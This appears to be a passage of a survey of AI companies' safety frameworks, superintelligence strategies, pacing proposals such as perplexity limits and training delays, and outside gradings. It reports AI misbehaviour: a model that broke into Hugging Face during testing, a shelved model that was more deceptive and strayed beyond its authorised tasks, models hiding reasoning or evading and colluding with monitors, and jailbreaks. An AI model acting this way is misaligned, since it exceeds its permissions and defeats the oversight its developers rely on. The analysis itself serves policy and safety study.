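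The Preparedness Framework calls for testing models with few restrictions. This is good practice, but it can make the test the most dangerous thing a company does with a model. The framework's safeguards against misalignment apply to "large-scale" internal use, which may not include a test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it thought riskiest, and left some other work with tools unmonitored. OpenAI could therefore have followed its framework exactly and still had the accident, which is a strong reason for the rewrite.

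The framework had a more visible effect on Astra, which was not involved in the accident. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also says the framework guided it in June 2025, when it prepared stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology.

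The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

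OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is better evidence of restraint than a delay would have been. OpenAI's loss was limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The decision is also better evidence about OpenAI's staff than about its framework, which sets no pass mark for alignment. Different managers could have released the same model and argued that they had complied with the framework.

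## What the companies plan for AI that exceeds human ability

Safety frameworks mostly govern the next model. Their safeguards depend on people reading a model's output and noticing when something is wrong. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make that impossible, because reviewers may be unable to check a design or code that no human could have written.

Companies have written about AI that exceeds human ability mainly in essays, research papers and proposals to governments. Late in 2025, the Future of Life Institute searched eight companies' publications for a strategy to control or align artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. It found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though all three regularly updated their research and planning on the subject. Meta and xAI had only started to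 engage with it. The Institute found no public policy on existential risk at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and Z.ai said it had no explicit strategy yet but was developing one.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's safety team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. The paper is about preventing civilisation-scale harm from systems that perform at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The team identifies four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which come from interactions among many people and systems. It proposes technical measures only for misuse and misalignment.

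The measures against misuse resemble those in the frameworks. The team proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model to have the right aims, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The second is to limit the damage if that training fails, by monitoring the model and restricting what it can access. The company would then decide whether to deploy the model based on a safety case, which could be an argument either that the model is unable to cause the harm or that the company would catch it trying.

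This approach works only if the AI systems that help with oversight are trustworthy and monitors can still catch a model that has information about the monitoring.

The clearest sign of failure would be that nobody could write a convincing safety case. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, that would have blocked release and some internal use, but not the training of a more capable model. The paper's definition of AGI also leaves a gap. The best human experts could probably still follow much of what a system at the 99th percentile does, but oversight gets much harder above that level.

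### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, depending on how hard alignment proves to be, and names six lines of research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal of having interpretability tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". Few goals in these documents specify both a date and a result. But tools that detect most problems could still miss the one that matters, and one objection in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index was that "detection is not prevention". Another 2025 essay from Anthropic, Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*, proposed continuous testing and overlapping safety mechanisms.

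On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the strategy behind this work, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would build AI carefully, publish its safety methods, and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to match it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

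Amodei's main assumption is that people can make the risks very small "with the right choices". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting competitors to copy them is not worth drawing those competitors into a race to superintelligence.

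Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is broader than the promises to delay in Anthropic's policy, because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. However, the company would stop only if its leaders changed their minds, and Amodei doesn't say what evidence would persuade them.

### OpenAI's principles

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing increasingly powerful systems and learning from each one. Its later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, describes AGI as part of a continuous process instead of a single transformative moment. This assumption supports the strategy, because lessons from one model are useful only if the next is fairly similar. The statement has five principles: embracing uncertainty, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control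 and community effort.

Learning from experience also works only if mistakes are small enough to recover from and developers have enough time between models to absorb the lessons, and faster AI research leaves them less time.

OpenAI tries to keep its models' written reasoning readable so that monitors can look for signs of bad intentions. It advises developers to be careful about training undesirable reasoning out of a model, because the model could learn to hide it. With Astra, the reasoning became harder to monitor, but no published rule limited how hard it could get before OpenAI had to stop.

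All three companies rely on layers of imperfect protection. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. But if 5% of dangerous actions are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, at least fifty times as many get through. Adding a fourth check that can't detect them either would hardly help. A model that is more capable than its overseers is especially likely to find actions that every check misses.

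### Anthropic's proposals to slow down

By autumn 2026, the companies were also discussing how fast to approach superintelligence. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reported that limits on model intelligence were a prominent topic in October at The Curve, an annual conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofits.

Amodei had already proposed three steps in his first essay on pacing: outside evaluators working inside the companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety. The November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, embed evaluators in the companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development.

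The most specific part is the speed limit, which would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve weight security and alignment, and says that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

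Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so staff can find better methods and use them when the run starts.

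Both assessments can be right, because six weeks could use up half of Anthropic's lead if that lead is three months, while giving the world two or three extra days. The forecast also doesn't measure the main benefit Amodei sought, better security and alignment for the next model. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic gets that benefit, because when Amodei explained the delay he gave a purpose and a minimum length but no test that the improvements must pass. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway.

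The waiting period would do more, because it applies to each new model and slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

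The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With a lead that short, the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead if solving alignment takes only a few extra months,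 but it would lose its lead long before the work was done if alignment takes five years.

### OpenAI's limit on how well models predict text

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

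They suggest perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text by assigning a probability to each possible token. If the correct token gets probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. The pretraining loss is the average over many tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to 1/3, the loss falls to about 1.10 and the perplexity to 3.

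*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. He acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

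On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

First, pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes later. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal score of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

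Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) suggests that a company could build an extremely capable model that doesn't use the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but could still do dangerous work.

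The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had anticipated part of this criticism. He listed four difficulties: comparing figures across companies, linking perplexity to tests that companies can act on, accounting for advances outside pretraining, and not knowing how low perplexity can go. He also proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements.

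Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress a limit on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models improved overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a year's usual progress would take about 23 months under a limit. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

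These objections are good reasons to use other measures alongside perplexity, but not to discard it. Larsen and his co-authors think that a limit would help, though less than other pacing measures, and that perplexity is harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case. Kaplan wants to add measures of a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also includes figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

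### What the proposals define

Pacing rules need the same parts as the frameworks' stopping rules, and several of the proposals leave at least one of them undefined.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What lets work continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's decision to require better security and alignment | Anthropic | At least six weeks, with no published test |
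| Anthropic's 14-day experiment | A new frontier model | Anthropic | 14 days pass |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | A model with "significantly greater capabilities" | A qualified agency can extend the wait | 60–90 days, or longer |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A level of perplexity and other measures, not yet set | Not specified | Proof of enough safeguards |
| Companies' calls for a pause, first half of 2026 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

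The entries in the last row come from the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical and verifiable terms, and none committed to moving first.

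The November proposals are more specific. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a sensible test. But they don't say what level of monitoring would be enough or, as Constantin notes, what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The waiting period has the clearest end condition, a fixed number of days, but there is no guarantee that anyone will understand the model by then.

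Amodei also wants governments to be able to use a defined administrative process to block training or deployment that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but expects arguments about what counts as unacceptable, because the science of assessing these risks is still weak.

### How likely the strategies are to work

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute also looked for quantitative safety plans, which would put limits on the risk that control or alignment fails, but found none at any of the eight companies.

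The 2026 evidence suggests this is still true of the leading companies. Amodei calls the achievable risk "very small" without giving a number, and Anthropic's August risk report also described risk in words. In July, the Institute was still urging Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. OpenAI has become meaningfully more open by publishing perplexity figures, but these measure what its models can do, not how likely the company is to keep them under control.

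The missing estimates matter because companies justify building dangerous technology partly by arguing that the world is safer if they take part. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Anthropic's training delay, illustrated a version of this argument with hypothetical numbers. In his example, things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly but only 60% if someone else does, so Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

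Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first. Taking part then raises the overall chance of success from 60% to 70%. But if its participation also intensifies the race and lowers every company's chance of success by 15 percentage points, the overall chance falls to 55%, and the world would have been better off without Anthropic in the race. Anyone who accepts the argument for taking part therefore needs a view on both effects, but the companies have not published estimates of either.

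A wide estimate of the chance of failure, such as 5% to 30%, would be useful if it came with reasons. A precise estimate would be misleading, since nobody has data on superintelligence.

### Whether a research agenda is a plan

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote its April 2025 paper, has argued online with a critic about whether the company has a plan for misaligned superintelligence. The critic thought it had none and should say so clearly, both internally and in public, even if there were good reasons for this. In the critic's view, the company's leaders could then either correct the problem or use the admission to help calm the race between companies.

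Their disagreement was partly about how research works. The critic accepted that modest projects, of up to about ten person-years, often start without a plan, but offered to bet at ten to one that the Apollo programme, the Manhattan Project and similar efforts all had high-level roadmaps quite early, even if many details later changed. When asked for a standard, the critic suggested a list of the core technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, all of which might fail.

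Shah replied that the paper easily met this standard, but that people in AI safety usually mean something quite different by a "plan". The critic doubted that the paper dealt with superintelligence at all. Shah pointed to its chapter on misalignment, particularly the part on amplified oversight, but didn't expect it to change the critic's mind because it was written for other readers.

Shah has a good case against critics who demand a proven route to safety. Researchers can't schedule a discovery, and a company that promised to solve alignment by a certain date would deserve suspicion. It is also unfair, by the critics' own standard, to say that Google DeepMind has nothing, since its paper identifies problems and proposes ways to tackle them.

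But a plan can allow for uncertainty. A company could say which results it needs before it trains a model beyond a certain level, who will judge them, and what it will do if it doesn't get them. Deciding in advance what would count as failure is more important for superintelligence than it was for Apollo, because Apollo's engineers could try again after a rocket failed a test, while a company building superintelligence may not get a second attempt. By this measure, the April 2025 paper is a serious research agenda but not a plan.

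Some critics think that even a detailed company plan would be inadequate because it leaves the company to decide whether to proceed. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan which fails if the head of an AI company refuses "is no plan at all". It calls for governments to take that decision away from the companies through a globally coordinated halt.

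The critic's request to Shah was much more modest, and a company could meet it without slowing down or revealing secrets. Z.ai came close to meeting it when it told the Institute that it had no explicit strategy but was developing one. This admission gives governments and the public a more accurate idea of how prepared the company is, though it doesn't make Z.ai's models safer.

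## How outside reviewers have graded the plans

METR's survey recorded which subjects each framework covers. Other reviewers have judged the frameworks' quality, mostly harshly. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks criterion by criterion. The Future of Life Institute asked experts to grade the companies. Three writers in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, gave no grades but argued that the frameworks depend on knowledge nobody has.

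### Scoring the texts

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from a model of risk management that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking, and are sorted into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. The last column of the table gives the score of a hypothetical framework that copies the best provision any company has on each criterion.

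| Group | What it covers | Median | Best company | Best of each combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known and unknown dangers, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which thresholds follow from that | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
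| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 50% for a decent one with important gaps. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% require increasing detail. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it will. For example, xAI lost marks because its February 2025 draft committed it to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but the August version says only that it "may notify" them.

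Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. These scores are for the plans as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten.

All twelve companies scored zero on three criteria. None defines acceptable risk in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability. None explains why its risk tolerance departs from the norms of other industries, and none promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Scores were also very low for looking for unknown dangers, where no company got more than 10%, and for measures against loss of control, where the median was 6%.

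The combined score of 54% is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. (The paper's abstract gives 51%, apparently because it uses OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis instead of the combined 39%.) Companies have the most to copy in governance. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and an AI company could set them up without new science. In risk analysis, even the best provisions together reach only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

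One criterion, for example, is whether a company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it will accept for each kind of danger. Meta got 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind got 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms, and it expressly sets no criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment. Meta doesn't state how likely it would allow any of its listed outcomes to be, and it got only 10% and 0% on the two stricter criteria that require probabilities.

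This criterion makes up about 2.3% of the total, so the 65-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is worth about 1.5 points overall. Meta finished about one point ahead, so Google DeepMind would have ranked higher if the two had scored equally on this criterion.

The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and they didn't score the published policies of an airline or a nuclear operator on the same criteria, so readers can't tell whether a well-run company in a mature industry would get 90% or 50%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third, and got 90% for its management risk committee when no other company got more than 25%. G42's result may mostly reflect that the framework's writers knew what the graders look for.

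### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers much more than frameworks. Its 37 indicators, in six domains, include benchmark results, lawsuits over chatbots, protection for whistleblowers and military work. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

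| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

These grades come from the index's table. The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall in one place, but a C+ corresponds to a score of 2.3, just above OpenAI's.

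The reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They credited Google DeepMind with matching its security levels sensibly to RAND's scale. They also credited Meta with strong work on how attacks might unfold, but found its treatment of chemical and biological weapons inadequate. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no frameworks but got a D-, just below the D given to xAI, which has one. Their grades were partly due to credit for having dedicated safety teams.

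The existential safety grade covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers graded the three leading companies higher than the rest, mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another doubted that alignment was enough as a main strategy, because models can do harm by being too compliant, for instance by flattering a user who is losing touch with reality.

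Some of the criticism has become dated since June. Reviewers said that Anthropic had no independent audit and little outside testing, but METR staff later spent eleven weeks inside the company. Other criticism still applies. The Institute told OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, but the framework that gives them this power remains in force.

### The argument that the frameworks are overconfident

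In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, writing for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole. They start by comparing AI with ordinary engineering. Engineers can estimate the most people a bridge collapse could kill, but AI developers don't know the limits of the harm they could cause, and some of their leaders talk about human extinction.

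The authors argue that a company in that position should estimate the total risk it creates, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and stop if this outweighs the benefits. They compare this to crossing a minefield, where a walker has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones they can't yet detect. The authors find that most frameworks attempt the first of these and almost none attempts the last.

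Their case rests on four claims about the frameworks:

- Companies list particular dangers instead of estimating the total risk.
- They rely on tests that can miss a dangerous ability.
- They treat their safeguards as more robust than they are.
- They don't estimate the chance of failure or say how much remaining risk they would accept.

If all four are true, a company that declares a model safe enough is more confident than its evidence allows.

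In 2025, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any single threat that posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that many small threats could still add up to a large total risk. In a hypothetical case with 50 independent threats, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of a catastrophe would be almost 5%.

The reviewers also inserted words they thought the companies had left out. Where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models "reaching" a threshold, the reviewers wrote "assessed as reaching", as a reminder that the assessment could be wrong.

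### How the argument fits the later versions

The claim about lists still holds, and is now stronger for OpenAI. Collman and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework, which included a continual search for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. OpenAI replaced that text in the same month, and Stelling and colleagues gave the replacement 0% for identifying unknown dangers. Anthropic wrote in its first risk report under the 2026 policy that it focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The claim was a little unfair to Meta. Collman and colleagues wrote that Meta ignores any scenario it can't explicitly anticipate, but Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75% for promising to add newly discovered dangers to its assessments after release.

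OpenAI and Anthropic are now more open about the limits of their tests, as OpenAI's early warning about Astra showed. But neither has published an estimate of how often its tests miss something.

Collman and colleagues also warned that a model might evade a weaker AI monitor, or collude with a monitor that is a copy of itself. OpenAI's 2026 system passes suspicious activity to more powerful investigators. This helps with the problem of weak monitors, but the investigators only receive activity that the first detectors flag.

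The paper's claim about safeguards now looks too strong. It said that protections against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, tend to fail within days or minutes of release, and that there was no principled reason to expect this to change. The higher refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra is real progress, though it would not stop a persistent attacker by itself. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests. If each attempt had that same chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 59% of the time, unless OpenAI's filters or monitors intervened.

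On numbers, the critique needs no correction, since none of the leading companies has published the probability of catastrophe that it would accept.

The critique also faulted Google DeepMind for treating automated AI research as a form of misuse, as though the danger came from outsiders getting hold of the model. It argued that the main danger was a developer using such a model itself and building something nobody could control. Google DeepMind has since combined its work on automated research with its work on misalignment, which answers much of this objection.

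Missing numbers may not be a sign of unjustified confidence, since a company might leave out a probability because it is too uncertain to give one. Collman and colleagues reply that even a rough guess is informative, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. They add that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would stop. This is a good answer, because a company that goes ahead has judged the risk acceptable whether or not it writes down a figure. They are less convincing on motives. They write that the gaps are "not a coincidence" and suspect commercial pressure, but concede that they can only guess at the mix of causes.

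They also believe that extinction-level disaster is very likely. Their four claims don't depend on that belief, and someone who puts the chance at 1% would have the same reason to ask for the companies' own estimates.

### How far the graders agree

Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both graded the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, but they differed on the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent gradings would be, because the Institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The Institute's reviewers did the grading themselves, though, and some of the frameworks had changed between the two assessments.

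Graders with other standards get very different results, so readers can learn little from a percentage unless they know the grader's criteria. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* compared companies' statements with British government guidance and gave Google DeepMind 75%, before the company had published a framework.

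A framework's score can also change without any change to its text. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gave OpenAI 30% for its coverage of known dangers. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 63% on very similar criteria, although OpenAI's framework still dated from April. Meta's score for risk identification as a whole fell from 33% to 23%, and Stelling and colleagues mention only xAI and Google DeepMind updating their frameworks during the study. Some of the detailed criteria differed, which may explain part of these changes.

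Such changes largely cancel out in the totals. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) gives SaferAI's July 2025 scores as 35% for Anthropic and 22% for Meta, each within a point of the later result. Readers can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's 2025 framework was more complete than Cohere's, but not that Meta's was better than Google DeepMind's.

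### Whether the reviewers' views decide the grades

Several of the Institute's indicators involve political judgments. For example, a company gets credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company with excellent safeguards would score lower on this indicator if it thought carefully about the proposal and rejected it.

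Military work is another example. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in one such strike, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision. Reviewers could give different grades on the same facts depending on whether they accept that standard.

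Because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's average. They can still test how much the reviewers' views on superintelligence affect the grades by recalculating them without existential safety. Anthropic would rise from a C+ to a B-, and OpenAI from a C to a C+, but the top four companies would stay in the same order.

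Changes in grades over time are harder to interpret. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but the Institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer in that period. Either change could easily account for a difference this small.

SaferAI's method also involves a value judgment, since SaferAI lowers companies' scores for leaving themselves discretion. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended flexibility because overly rigid commitments can, he argues, distort a company's assessment of risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility suits a document that helps a company learn. The low scores they gave are more damaging if the public is supposed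 to use the document to hold the company to account, because it can hardly do so when the important promises are worded with "may".

### Scores, conduct and disclosure

A company can score well for a promise and then break it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a short report on a model and its tests), although xAI had promised in its framework to share test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for cyber abilities in xAI's draft framework, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version a month later. OpenAI had the second-highest score of the twelve, and its framework was in force when one of its models broke into Hugging Face.

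The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison of frameworks with conduct, because it also grades companies on current harms, a domain that covers safety benchmarks and harms that have already happened. Anthropic got the best grade for both its framework and current harms. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no frameworks, got a C- for current harms, while Meta and xAI, which do, got a D- and an F. The reviewers criticized Meta and xAI partly for sexual images of minors and failures to protect children, which safety frameworks mostly don't cover. The comparison therefore tests whether companies with good frameworks are more careful in general, and suggests that a good framework is an unreliable sign of this.

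Nobody can yet test whether companies with better frameworks cause fewer catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. In health care, discouragingly, countries' scores for epidemic preparedness predicted their results poorly. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the grades are "not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production".

Disclosure helps a company's grade. The Institute sent all nine companies a survey, and the five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, are also the top five in the overall ranking. Answering earns credit directly, because participation is one of the indicators, and it gives reviewers more evidence to reward. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer, so disclosure may not be the only reason for their better grades.

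SaferAI tried to reduce this advantage. Its 2024 ratings had considered everything a company published, which favoured large companies that publish a lot, so Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks. Detail within a framework still raises its score. Amazon got the highest score for security, 74%, after describing its measures over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and got zero. Its security could be as good as Amazon's, but outsiders can't tell. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of safety research but got 12% for governance, because its framework is vague about who makes decisions.

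Under SaferAI's weights, a company with no management risk committee could easily raise its total score by about 1.4 points by describing a good one. A perfect promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings would add less than 0.2 points, although it would do more to help the public find out whether the committee was useful.

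## Compared with safety plans for medicines, medical devices and clinical trials

SaferAI scored the frameworks against an ideal that no AI company comes close to meeting. The frameworks can also be compared with plans that companies write in health care, where regulators require the developers of many products to set out the risks in writing before those products reach patients.

### The European plan for a medicine

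A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the European Union must submit a risk management plan with its application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The contents come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012). The plan must:

- describe what the company knows about the medicine's safety;
- explain how the company will find out more;
- document the measures that will prevent or reduce the risks, and assess whether they work;
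- document any duties that regulators imposed as a condition of approval.

A summary must list these duties with a timeframe for each. If the plan mentions further studies, it must also make clear whether the company volunteered to do them or regulators demanded them.

These rules will stay in force for a while. The EU published a reform of its medicines law on 3 December 2026, but most of it will apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

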